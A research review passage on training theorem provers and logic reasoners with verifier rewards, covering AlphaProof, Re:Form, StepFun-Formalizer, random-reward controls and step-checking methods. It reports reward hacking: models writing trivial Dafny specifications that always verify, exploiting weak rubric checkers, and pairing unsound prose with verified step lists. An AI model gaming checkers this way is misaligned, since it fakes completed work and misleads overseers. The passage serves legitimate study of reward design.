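AlphaProof, Leanabell-Prover-V2 and Re:Form all used a checker's verdicts during training, which is different from checking a finished proof. Lean can confirm a proof from any source, so its acceptance doesn't show how a model learned to write the proof.

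### AlphaProof's training loop

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's AlphaProof in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof builds a Lean proof one tactic at a time. After each tactic, Lean returns what remains to be proved. A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads this, proposes several options for the next tactic and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. A search program tries the options in Lean and mostly explores the promising branches.

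The network first learned from general code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many translations per problem. The main training then repeats this loop:

1. A scheduler picks a statement and randomly decides whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it.
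2. The search runs until Lean accepts a proof or the computing budget runs out.
3. The network learns to imitate the tactics in accepted proofs and disproofs, and to predict how many tactics were left at each point.

AlphaProof receives a formal reward of −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, only the longest branch counts. Two branches of four tactics together score −4, while branches of two and six score −6, although both pairs contain eight tactics. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

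AlphaProof trains its network to imitate only successful attempts, so it needs a steady supply of them. GRPO also uses failures, making the tokens of a failed proof less likely. The tactic-level credit that Kim and Yun tested penalizes even the sound tactics in a failed proof.

Every proof also has to pass a separate final check, which runs the complete file through Lean and confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. AlphaProof's software uses private axioms during the search, for example to set aside unfinished subgoals. Without the final check, a proof could rely on one of these private axioms and earn the reward without proving the theorem.

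### Getting enough accepted proofs

Verifiers rarely accept attempts at hard problems. If a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, about 98% of groups of 24 attempts contain no accepted proof and so give no signal.

AlphaProof's scheduler deals with this partly through a curriculum that favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time over those it always or never solves. The scheduler also raises the search budget after each failure, up to a limit.

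Subgoals help because the search can solve them separately. Suppose a proof has two independent parts and each attempt at a part succeeds 10% of the time. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds 1% of the time, so the search needs about 100 attempts on average. If it works on one part at a time and keeps the first success for each, it needs about ten attempts per part, or 20 in total.

For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues continue training at test time on variants of each problem. Gemini writes simpler and more general versions, possible lemmas and analogous problems, and a program systematically alters the assumptions and goals. Promising variants are used to generate more for up to 15 rounds, yielding hundreds of thousands of statements per problem. A copy of AlphaProof then runs the usual training loop on the variants and the original. It can learn from proofs of the easier variants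 before it can prove the original.

The next table shows the percentage of problems solved in two sets that AlphaProof did not train on. The first has 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the second has 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU is Google's processor for AI.

| Method | Average computing per problem | IMO problems (%) | Putnam problems (%) |
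|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The last row is 15 to 17 points above the 12-hour search, but it uses 1,000 times as much compute. If search kept improving at the rate seen between two minutes and 12 hours, 1,000 times as much search would add 12 to 14 points. Search may well level off before then, but the published results include no search on that scale. They show that training on variants works, but not how much better it is than searching longer.

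At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one below the gold-medal threshold. The three problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as all functions with some property, so Gemini first proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

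### Lean's error messages in the reasoning

A rejected proof comes with an error message, but a reward of 0 doesn't include that information. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons in English and writes a first proof, which Lean compiles. If the proof fails, the software inserts the error message into the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there with a corrected proof.

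In one of their examples, the model has to show that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational. It finds the right library theorem but supplies the fact that $y$ is nonzero as a *real* number, when the theorem requires that $y$ be nonzero as a *rational* number. Lean reports the mismatch, and the model replaces that line. A mathematician would see no difference between the two facts, so the reasoning was sound and only the Lean code was wrong.

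The researchers started from two 7-billion-parameter provers, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They first trained both on several thousand examples, many of them failed proofs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had corrected. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of about 1.0 for compilation and 0.2 for the format. The updates excluded the tokens in Lean's messages because the model did not write them.

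The table gives the percentage of problems in the MiniF2F test set that each model proved in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Training | Kimina-Prover (%) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning without error messages | 65.5 | 75.6 |
| With error messages, first proof only | 64.7 | 75.4 |
| With error messages, after one correction | 68.4 | 76.6 |

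The third row shows that training with error messages did little to improve the first proof. The correction accounted for 3.7 of the Kimina version's 5.3 points and all of the DeepSeek version's gain, so the models learned to use Lean's feedback more than to write valid proofs without it. An attempt with a correction can contain two proofs, so the comparison with 32 single proofs favors the trained models. On this test, the trained models still did better than the starting models, which reached only 67.2% and 76.2% even with 128 attempts.

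On other benchmarks, the weaker prover gained and the stronger one did not. With 128 attempts on ProverBench, a mix of competition and textbook problems, the Kimina version rose from 34.8% to 42.9%, while the DeepSeek version fell from 50.8% to 48.7%. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of useful training problems. They kept only statements that the model proved in one to four of eight attempts, which left 3,800 for the weaker prover and 1,700 for the stronger one. Hard competition problems are already scarce, and this filter removes many because the model never solves them.

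They also tried to reward the quality of accepted proofs. The Kimina version scored 68.4% with the plain reward, 69.2% with extra points based on the number of tactics, 68.0% with points for powerful automatic tactics, and 67.2% with points for closing many goals per tactic. The variants differ from the plain reward by only one to three problems. The tactic-count variant is also hard to interpret, because it was meant to favour short proofs, but the published formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour long ones.

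### Dafny specifications that say too little

A theorem prover is given the statement to prove and cannot change it. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the statement themselves. They used Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research in which programmers attach a formal specification to their code. A precondition (`requires`) limits the inputs, and a postcondition (`ensures`) specifies what must be true of the output. For a program that adds the integers from 1 to $n$, the postcondition might be `s == n * (n + 1) / 2`. Dafny turns the code and its specification into formulas and uses Z3 to check that the code satisfies the specification.

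The model receives code without a specification and has to add one. The first version of the reward gave points if the result compiled and if Dafny verified it. The models soon exploited this by leaving out clauses that were hard to verify and adding empty ones, such as `ensures -1.111 == -1.111`, which is true of any code. Z3 can also fail to confirm a true specification, especially a detailed one, so a reward for verification alone pushes the model toward less detailed specifications.

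Yan and colleagues therefore added a comparison with a reference specification:

$$\text{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \text{Pre}_{\text{model}} \qquad\qquad \text{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (\text{Post}_{\text{model}} \Rightarrow \text{Post}_{\text{ref}})$$

The first condition is that the model's specification allows every input the reference allows. The second is that its guarantees imply the reference's guarantees on those inputs. Dafny checks both. A specification that guarantees nothing fails the second condition unless the reference also guarantees nothing.

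The results below are for the smallest and largest of five models, on 512 programs that they did not train on.

| Model and training | Verified (%) | At least as strong as the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, examples only | 33.6 | 18.0 |
| … then reward for verification | 92.8 | 20.7 |
| … then reward with comparison | 65.8 | 30.1 |
| 14 billion parameters, examples only | 62.9 | 34.2 |
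| … then reward for verification | 92.6 | 37.3 |
| … then reward with comparison | 85.9 | 55.3 |

Rewarding verification alone nearly tripled the smallest model's verification rate but raised the share of strong specifications by less than 3 points. When the reward also included the comparison, fewer specifications passed, but more of them were strong. This is an unusually clear case of a model learning to satisfy a formal checker without doing the intended task, and of a better reward reducing the problem.

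Training with the comparison also helped on harder programs that chain several functions together, though performance remained poor. A version of the 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or exceeded the reference on 7.7% of them, up from 4.7% after training on examples only.

Among 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the comparison, the researchers found only four trivial specifications. They classed 51 others as unverifiable and 60 as too weak, although the "weak" group includes cases in which the comparison did not parse.

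The main limitation is that the references are not reliable either, as one of the "weak" cases shows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, and the pipeline checked only that they verified. In this case, the program handles weather data. The model's precondition required humidity and pressure to be at least 0. The reference required every value to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius and makes sense only for temperatures. The model failed the first condition because its precondition excluded negative humidity, which the reference allows.

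The paper's main example of a superior specification has a problem too. The program looks for a princess in a grid. The reference specification applies only to grids that contain one and requires the program to return her position. The model's specification also covers grids without a princess. If both returned coordinates are −1, there is no princess, and if neither is −1, she is at that position. As printed, it sets no requirement when exactly one coordinate is −1. The position (−1, 0) therefore satisfies the model's specification but not the reference, so the model's version is not stronger. Perhaps Dafny could rule out that case from the code, since the researchers insert the comparison into the program before checking it.

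A specification that earns full reward describes what the code does, which may not be what the programmer wanted. The researchers gave a trained model a faulty absolute-value function that returned negative numbers unchanged. The model wrote the sensible postcondition `y >= 0`, and Dafny rejected the program, which exposed the bug. During training, the same specification would have lost the points for verification, while one that accurately described the faulty behavior could have earned them.

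### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Theorem provers have the same weakness at an earlier stage, when the problem is translated into Lean. Before the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof's translation system correctly translated 60% of 50 IMO problems on a single try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. For the competition itself, Hubert and colleagues had experts translate the problems by hand, after consulting the judges, who mainly cared whether the system could solve the formal statements. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to formalize that the experts' attempts on the first day failed.

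Mistranslations do little harm in AlphaProof's training, because AlphaProof can still prove or disprove the mistranslated statement. They matter when someone wants to know whether the original claim is true, and how much they matter depends on the mistake.

A false translation is fairly safe because it has no proof. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *StepFun-Formalizer*. Victoria needs at least 550 doughnuts, which are sold by the dozen at $7.49 per dozen, so she must buy 46 dozen for $344.54. An older model's translation applied the $7.49 price to each doughnut. The 46 dozen would then cost $4,134.48, so the claim that the minimum cost is $344.54 becomes false and a prover could not prove it.

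Other mistakes make the statement easier to prove. A translation may keep only one direction of an "if and only if", so a valid proof settles only half of the problem. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. Hubert and colleagues found false statements and statements with contradictory assumptions in MiniF2F, and corrected them before testing.

#### Rewarding equivalence to a reference

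StepFun-Formalizer uses reinforcement learning to train a model to translate problems from English into Lean. The model reasons about how to express a problem, then writes a Lean statement. It receives a reward of 1 if that statement is provably equivalent to a reference statement that people wrote or reviewed, and 0 otherwise.

To test equivalence, a program assumes the model's statement and tries to derive the reference from it in Lean, then does the same in the other direction. The only search tool allowed is `exact?`, a simple tactic that looks for a direct proof from known facts and library theorems. The proof must use the assumed statement.

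These restrictions make the test fast and also help it measure whether two statements mean the same thing. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, because each holds whatever one assumes. A powerful prover could therefore "derive" the infinity of the primes from 2 + 2 = 4 by proving it from scratch. Requiring the proof to use the assumption helps, but a prover could mention it without needing it. The test measures meaning only while the prover is too weak to solve the problem on its own. AlphaProof's developers used a low-compute version of AlphaProof for a similar test when they trained their translator. That choice carries more of this risk on easy problems.

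A weak search can also miss real equivalences, so some good translations receive no reward. Wu and colleagues estimated how often this happens by also testing 320 translations with a 20-billion-parameter prover. It accepted only three more, but took four times as long and needed eight graphics processors. Such misses therefore seem rare, although the larger prover was not strong by later standards and may have missed some equivalences too.

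Reinforcement learning modestly improved the 7-billion-parameter model, raising its average rate of equivalent translations on three benchmarks from 25.8% to 30.3% over 450 training steps. With a single attempt per problem, the 32-billion-parameter version produced equivalent translations for 40.5% of competition-style problems similar to its training data, 26.7% of ProverBench problems and 6.9% of combinatorics problems.

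Wu and colleagues also report that an automatic prover proved 4,940 of 10,000 statements from their 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 4,549 from the older translator. This is weaker evidence of quality, because the increase could come from fewer false translations or from more translations that make the problem too easy.

The reward also depends on the references being correct, and one of the paper's worked examples has a false one. The problem asks for a proof that if a function is complex-differentiable on an open set and its real part is constant, the function is constant. The Lean reference translates this faithfully, but the claim is false. The set could consist of two separate discs, with the function equal to 0 on one and to the imaginary unit $i$ on the other. The real part is then 0 everywhere, but the function takes two values. The theorem needs the assumption that the set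 is connected, which textbooks often leave implicit. If a model added that assumption, its statement would be true but no longer equivalent to the reference, so it would earn 0.

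## How a model earns reward for form without logic

Z3 and Lean very rarely accept an invalid inference in the formulas they receive. But a reward based on their results also depends on text they don't check and on a format that a model can learn without learning logic. In a few experiments, researchers have observed models exploiting these gaps during training. More often, the evidence shows only that a reward could be exploited, or that scores rose for reasons unrelated to logic.

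### Sound lists after unsound prose

PRoSFI, the method of Chen and colleagues, checks the step list but not the prose before it, and they concede that a full reward therefore doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Suppose a model answers the Hattie problem with this prose:

> Everyone who stands up for their principles has moral courage. Hattie has moral courage, so she stands up for her principles. Candy gains respect if she stands up for hers, so Hattie gains respect too.

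The first sentence reverses the rule `h4`, which says that everyone with courage stands up for their principles. The last sentence applies a rule about Candy to Hattie. If the model then writes the correct two-entry list, citing `h3` and `h4` in the first entry and `h1` and `s1` in the second, both entries pass and the response earns 1.0. Another response might argue correctly in prose but leave `h4` out of the first entry's dependencies. The prover then couldn't derive that entry's conclusion, so the response would earn only 0.3. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training would reinforce the faulty prose along with the sound list.

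This example shows what the reward permits, but there is little evidence on how often models do it. In the trained response that Chen and colleagues print for this problem, the prose and the list make the same inferences from the same premises. Writing the prose probably also helps the model work out what to put in the list. If so, bad prose would often lower its reward. When Chen and colleagues read ten PRoSFI outputs by hand, they found invalid deductions in five. They don't report how many of the five had earned the full reward, so we can't tell from the sample whether the errors were in text that the prover had checked.

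A one-command Lean proof has the same weakness, since it can bypass the steps the model wrote in English. The consistency rewards in *VeriLogic* and in SPRING, the method of Ali and colleagues, do not fix this, because neither depends on the English reasoning. When the right answer to a *VeriLogic* problem is "unknown", a response can earn every available point without proving anything, provided its verdicts, answer and layout are right.

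One remedy is to place each formula beside the sentence it represents. Chen and colleagues describe this layout in their introduction, but in their published prompt they ask for all the prose first and then the full list of formulas. If the two were paired, a separate program could translate each sentence into a formula $f$ and compare it with the formula $g$ beside it. The formulas are equivalent if a solver finds both $f \land \neg g$ and $g \land \neg f$ unsatisfiable.

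The comparison has to include premises as well as conclusions. In the Hattie example, the prose and the list have the same conclusion, that she stands up for her principles, so comparing only the conclusions would miss the first error. Comparing the rules would expose it, because someone with courage who does not stand up for their principles satisfies the prose version but not `h4`.

LogicReward, by Xu and colleagues, avoids the mismatch by translating and checking the prose itself, with no separate list, but translation errors then affect the reward directly. The grammar-based test by Clark and Katz could replace a second language model for the sentences it covers. For other sentences, translators still err so often that an equivalence test would probably work better as an audit of finished outputs than as a condition for reward. Readers who need a guarantee can rely on the verified list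 and ignore the prose.

### What VeriLogic's random-reward control shows

Even if a training method raises accuracy, the reward may not be the reason. *VeriLogic* breaks down the improvement of Qwen3-8B on its six logic datasets:

| Setting | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, English problems | 80.70 |
| Untrained model, formalized problems | 90.00 |
| GRPO on formalized problems, random rewards | 91.94 |
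| GRPO on formalized problems, rewards for answer and format | 92.70 |

The two GRPO versions had the same inputs, starting model, sampling setup and training budget. In the control, the reward for each response was a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to whether the answer was right or followed the required layout.

The formalized problems account for 9.30 of the 12 points between the first row and the last, and the content of the reward accounts for 0.76, or about 13 of the 1,700 test problems. With that many problems, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so this experiment can't rule out that the real reward added nothing.

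The random-reward control replaces the answer and format rewards together, so it can't show whether the 0.76 points came from rewarding right answers or from rewarding the layout. *VeriLogic* reports this control only for Qwen3-8B. GRPO also raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.56 points and that of Qwen3-4B by 4.33, but there is no way to tell how much of those gains came from the reward's content.

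The 9.30 points from formalization may not come purely from structure either, because another model may have already done part of the reasoning. Generative AI tools wrote the formal versions, and the researchers kept a problem with the answer "true" or "false" only if Lean accepted a proof of that answer from the formal premises. Some of the problems ask whether one everyday sentence follows from another, for example whether "a person is making music" follows from "a man is playing a guitar". Lean can't connect these two sentences without a rule that links them, so the AI tool probably had to add the rule for such a problem to pass the filter. Qwen3-8B could then read that rule in its input.

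### Random and format-only rewards in other experiments

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported a much larger effect of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by GRPO and tested it on MATH-500. The first version of the paper by Shao and colleagues gives these gains:

| What earned reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
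| Answers that matched an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random reward) | 21.4 |
| Format alone | 13.8 |

A reward for format alone produced almost half the gain of a reward for correct answers. Researchers who tested only the format reward might have concluded that the model learned mathematics from it.

A low starting score explains part of these gains. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the same model's accuracy by 19.4 points over its default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing their starting scores with official or standardized results. Layout can lower a starting score. If a model solves 60% of problems but a program can't find the answer in a fifth of its outputs, its measured accuracy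 may be only 48%. Training that fixes the layout would then add 12 points without improving the reasoning.

#### Three explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which limits the relative change in a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.12 or fall to 0.08 before clipping applies. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to rise to 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping restricts only its decreases. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so on balance the tokens that were already likely become more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, this raised the share of responses that reasoned in program code without running it from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which Shao and colleagues attribute to differences in the habits that models learn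 before this training.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead argues that Qwen had already seen the test problems and that GRPO helped it retrieve memorized answers. On newly generated ten-step calculations, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward checks, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on a 2025 mathematics competition.

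*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It finds the clipping effect too small to teach the model anything and reports gains outside the Qwen family. It argues that strong models produce few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce few mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

#### The same random rewards, different models

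In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. One came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from early in the next stage, which uses more selective, task-focused data. They trained both checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses, and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems.

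| Source of the responses | Checkpoint in training | Starting accuracy (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same responses and rewards, so the effect depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the quality of the responses. The model is unlikely to have gained by memorizing test problems, because the problems were synthetic.

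In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs raised a later checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Some runs therefore improved greatly without real problems or informative rewards, as long as the prompt still described the task and the layout. This is the strongest evidence here that form alone can bring out an ability the model already has.

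The results also varied widely between runs. In the second row of the table, the run that reached 80% accounts for almost all of the average gain, and the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points each on average. A single random-reward control run could therefore easily mislead researchers into concluding that the real reward contributed almost nothing, or that random rewards have no effect.

VeriLogic's 91.94% result therefore needs to be repeated before anyone can conclude much from it. Testing other model families would also help, as would using problems newer than the model. Four of the six datasets first appeared in 2022 or earlier, well before Qwen3-8B, although their formal versions are new.

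### Separating the answer, the steps and the format

*Rubric as Reward* tried to separate these ingredients in five training runs. The best reward gave separate weights to the right answer, the steps that Z3 verified and the format. It also produced the most even accuracy across "true", "false" and "unknown". But with only 166 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the 6.6-point lead over the baseline may be due to chance.

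This result also doesn't show which ingredient caused the gain, because the winning reward contains all three. *Logic-Verified GRPO* trained the same model on problems from the same two sources and found that rewarding the answer alone raised accuracy about as much as a reward with Z3 step credit. The Z3 criterion may therefore have contributed little to accuracy in *Rubric as Reward* too, though it could still have affected the quality of the steps.

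Models with nearly the same accuracy differed considerably on the rubric's other criteria. The scores for premise use and completeness, which no program checked, fell as the others rose, which the paper calls an "optimization tax". One would expect this pattern from a model that learns to satisfy the checker at the expense of everything else. But the pattern could also be harmless, because a shorter proof that leaves out irrelevant premises might score lower on premise use without being less logical.

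PRoSFI has a similar problem of attribution. The model trained with step checks writes a step list, but the final-answer baseline writes only prose and an answer. If the first model reasons more soundly, the cause could be the prover's verdicts or simply the practice of writing each inference as a separate entry. Four training runs with the same step-list layout would separate these effects:

1. Reward only the right answer.
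2. Reward the right answer and a readable list, without running the prover.
3. Run the prover, but shuffle its verdicts among the right answers in each group.
4. Use the prover's real verdicts.

The second run measures the effect of rewarding format. The third shuffles the rewards within each group, so the advantages keep the same sizes but lose their connection to valid reasoning. The difference between the third and fourth runs is the best estimate of what the logic check adds. Each run should use several random seeds, given how much the results of Mao and colleagues varied.

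Developers can also make format only a condition for other rewards, instead of awarding points for it. In PRoSFI, a readable response with a wrong answer would then earn 0 instead of 0.1. Even a format reward that small can matter, because GRPO can turn it into a large advantage when nothing else in the group varies. Training would still reinforce the layout of responses with right answers, but no response could gain from layout alone.

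The drawback is that early in training, a model that seldom produces a readable list would seldom earn any reward. Developers can avoid this by first training the model on examples of the layout, as Liu and Xie did, or by giving format points only until most responses are readable. Neither solution fixes the mismatch between prose and formulas, since the Hattie response above already has a valid format.

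### Tidy steps and general skill

Training on formal reasoning can make a model's steps tidier without improving its logic in general. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared training data written in English with data in three symbolic styles. The study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, so its results concern the form of the reasoning and not whether models exploit a reward.

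The training problems came from ProntoQA and FLD, another artificial logic collection. In the structured symbolic style, a solution defines its symbols, translates the facts and then reasons in formulas. The researchers measured accuracy on Multi-LogiEval, a logic benchmark that was not part of the training data. They also evaluated the steps by three criteria:

- A step is valid if it follows from its premises.
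- A step is atomic if it applies a single minimal inference rule.
- A step is relevant if a later step uses its conclusion.

The table compares the English and structured symbolic styles with untrained models that saw a few examples in the prompt. The last three columns give the percentage of solutions in which every step met the criterion.

| Model and training data | Multi-LogiEval accuracy (%) | All valid (%) | All atomic (%) | All relevant (%) |
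|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 59.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 71.3 | 40.9 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, symbolic | 59.7 | 35.0 | 24.7 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 61.3 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 64.3 | 27.6 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, symbolic | 57.7 | 35.3 | 19.8 | 9.1 |

Training on symbolic data produced roughly twice the share of solutions with only atomic steps as training on English data. But on the unfamiliar benchmark, both models were more accurate with English data than with this symbolic data or either of the other two symbolic styles. After structured symbolic training, Llama did about as well as with prompting alone, and Qwen did slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that symbolic reasoning is harder for models because they were trained mostly on ordinary language.

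Training on English data produced more fully valid solutions with Llama, while training on symbolic data produced more with Qwen. Atomic steps are therefore a poor substitute for valid ones, even though both make reasoning look rigorous. Training in either style also lowered the share of solutions in which every step was relevant, most sharply with Qwen.

These step measurements may partly reflect familiarity with the required layout. With examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-R1 answered 77.3% of the FLD problems correctly, more than any of the fine-tuned models, but every step was valid in only 13.1% of its solutions. The evaluation required strict formatting that only the fine-tuned models had practised. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was over 98% accurate on 200 hand-checked steps, but at 98% accuracy per step it would still misjudge at least one step in about a quarter of 15-step solutions if its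 errors were independent.

To look for signs of understanding inside the models, Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activations, which of several candidate steps could come next. For Llama, the classifier's score rose from 32.0% to 51.5% after English training but only to 36.1% after structured symbolic training. For Qwen, neither style made much difference. At least for Llama, symbolic training produced tidier steps but did less to improve the model's internal representation of which steps follow.

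A developer who rewards formal steps can check for this trade-off by also testing the model on unfamiliar plain-English problems without the step list. Mixing English and symbolic examples might keep the advantages of both, but Zhou and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Exploitation observed during training

*Re:Form* describes the clearest case so far of models exploiting a formal checker. The models learned to write empty specifications that Dafny could easily verify. Comparing each specification with a reference reduced the problem.

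*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* observed the same kind of behavior in medical and science tasks where language models check responses against a list of criteria. With weak checkers, the reward rose considerably during training, but more reliable reference checkers did not confirm the improvement. The models exploited the weak checkers more as training went on. They often met only part of a criterion with several requirements, or relied on the checker to accept something the response only implied.

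Stronger checkers reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it. Where the rubric left out an important kind of failure, even a strong checker preferred the trained model's responses, while judges who did not use the rubric rated them worse overall. These checkers are language models and make mistakes that Z3 would not, but missing criteria are a problem for solvers too. If the reward does not require the prose to match the formulas, a model can earn it with prose that doesn't match, even when a solver correctly verifies every formula in the list.

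The paper also introduces a diagnostic called the self-internalization gap, which uses the probabilities that the model in training assigns to text and needs no checker. It can detect when a model trained with a weak checker has stopped improving. Developers could also score samples of the output with a better checker and keep those scores out of the reward. If the training reward keeps rising and the better checker's scores do not, the model is probably exploiting the first checker. For a step-list method, people could do the second check by comparing a sample of the prose with the formulas.

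Whether a model finds a weakness also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models too weak to produce the output that triggers an error can't exploit it. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after the researchers primed it to exploit the reward, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Most experiments with step checks have used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the lack of exploitation in them is weak evidence that the same rewards would be safe with much stronger models.

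## Do step checks track logical validity better than final answers?

Two research groups have directly compared step checks with final-answer rewards, with results that look very different. Chen and colleagues found that PRoSFI, their reward for step lists, more than tripled the share of responses with both a right answer and reasoning that a language model judged sound. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Proof-R1, later reran the comparison and found that step checks improved the steps of a stronger model but lowered the share of valid steps from the 7-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues had used.

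### The original comparison

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 ProverQA problems. They tested it on 64 hard problems and 128 extra-hard ones, with 16 responses to each problem. Another language model wrote the stories for the extra-hard set. A response counts as sound if its answer is right and the judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, finds no error in the reasoning.

| Training | Hard: right (%) | Hard: judged sound (%) | Extra-hard: right (%) | Extra-hard: judged sound (%) |
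|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward | 91.31 | 21.97 | 86.96 | 11.87 |
| Step checks, complete Lean proofs | 92.29 | 33.11 | 83.15 | 10.45 |
| Step checks, step lists (PRoSFI) | 92.97 | 76.07 | 91.94 | 56.10 |

Before training, the model answered 46.0% of the hard problems correctly and 9.0% of its responses were sound, so the judge accepted the reasoning behind about 20% of its correct answers. After final-answer training, that share was 24%. The model got far more answers right, but its reasoning was not much better. After training with PRoSFI, the share was 82%.

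The two models' accuracy on the hard problems differs by only 17 of 1,024 responses, but the 54-point gap in judged soundness is much too large to come from the choice of test problems. The gap's standard error would be about 7 points even if all 16 responses to a problem always got the same verdict, which would reduce the test to 64 observations. Chen and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so it is less clear how much the result would vary between runs.

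In the Lean row, the model received the same reward as in PRoSFI but had to write complete proofs, which it seldom managed. Its judged soundness was about 11 points higher than with the final-answer reward on the hard problems and slightly lower on the extra-hard ones. Rewarding verified steps seems to help much less when the model can seldom earn the reward.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Knights and Knaves puzzles, training on puzzles with three to seven islanders and testing on two to eight.

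| Islanders | Final-answer reward: right (%) | Final-answer reward: judged sound (%) | PRoSFI: right (%) | PRoSFI: judged sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.63 | 64.81 | 99.75 | 86.56 |
| 3 | 99.81 | 68.56 | 99.31 | 90.31 |
| 4 | 99.81 | 69.13 | 99.75 | 90.50 |
| 5 | 98.13 | 61.75 | 99.63 | 90.44 |
| 6 | 98.69 | 56.06 | 99.25 | 91.00 |
| 7 | 95.13 | 53.88 | 98.56 | 86.31 |
| 8 | 94.25 | 47.94 | 97.38 | 80.94 |

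PRoSFI's advantage grows from about 22 points on the small puzzles to about 33 on the largest. But the final-answer model does much better on these puzzles than on ProverQA, where the judge accepted only 22% of its responses to hard problems.

### Plausible stories and missing deductions

Chen and colleagues describe two typical errors of the final-answer model on ProverQA. In one problem, a person named Miracle is community-oriented. The model infers that Miracle is not self-centred, equates that with being selfless, and answers that Miracle is selfless. The premises do settle the question, but only by considering whether Miracle is a leader and applying two either-or conditions, and the model skips these steps.

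In the other problem, a man named Alvaro faces adversity and either stays motivated or pursues his goals. The model concludes that he overcame the challenge. This is not among the premises, although such a story would usually end that way.

In both mistakes, the model relies on ordinary reading instead of deduction. A language model wrote ProverQA's stories, so conclusions that follow from the premises may often sound plausible too. If so, a model that judges by plausibility would be right most of the time. Knights and Knaves puzzles have no such story, so a model can't use plausibility to judge whether Zoey is a knave. This could explain why final-answer training produced sounder reasoning on those puzzles.

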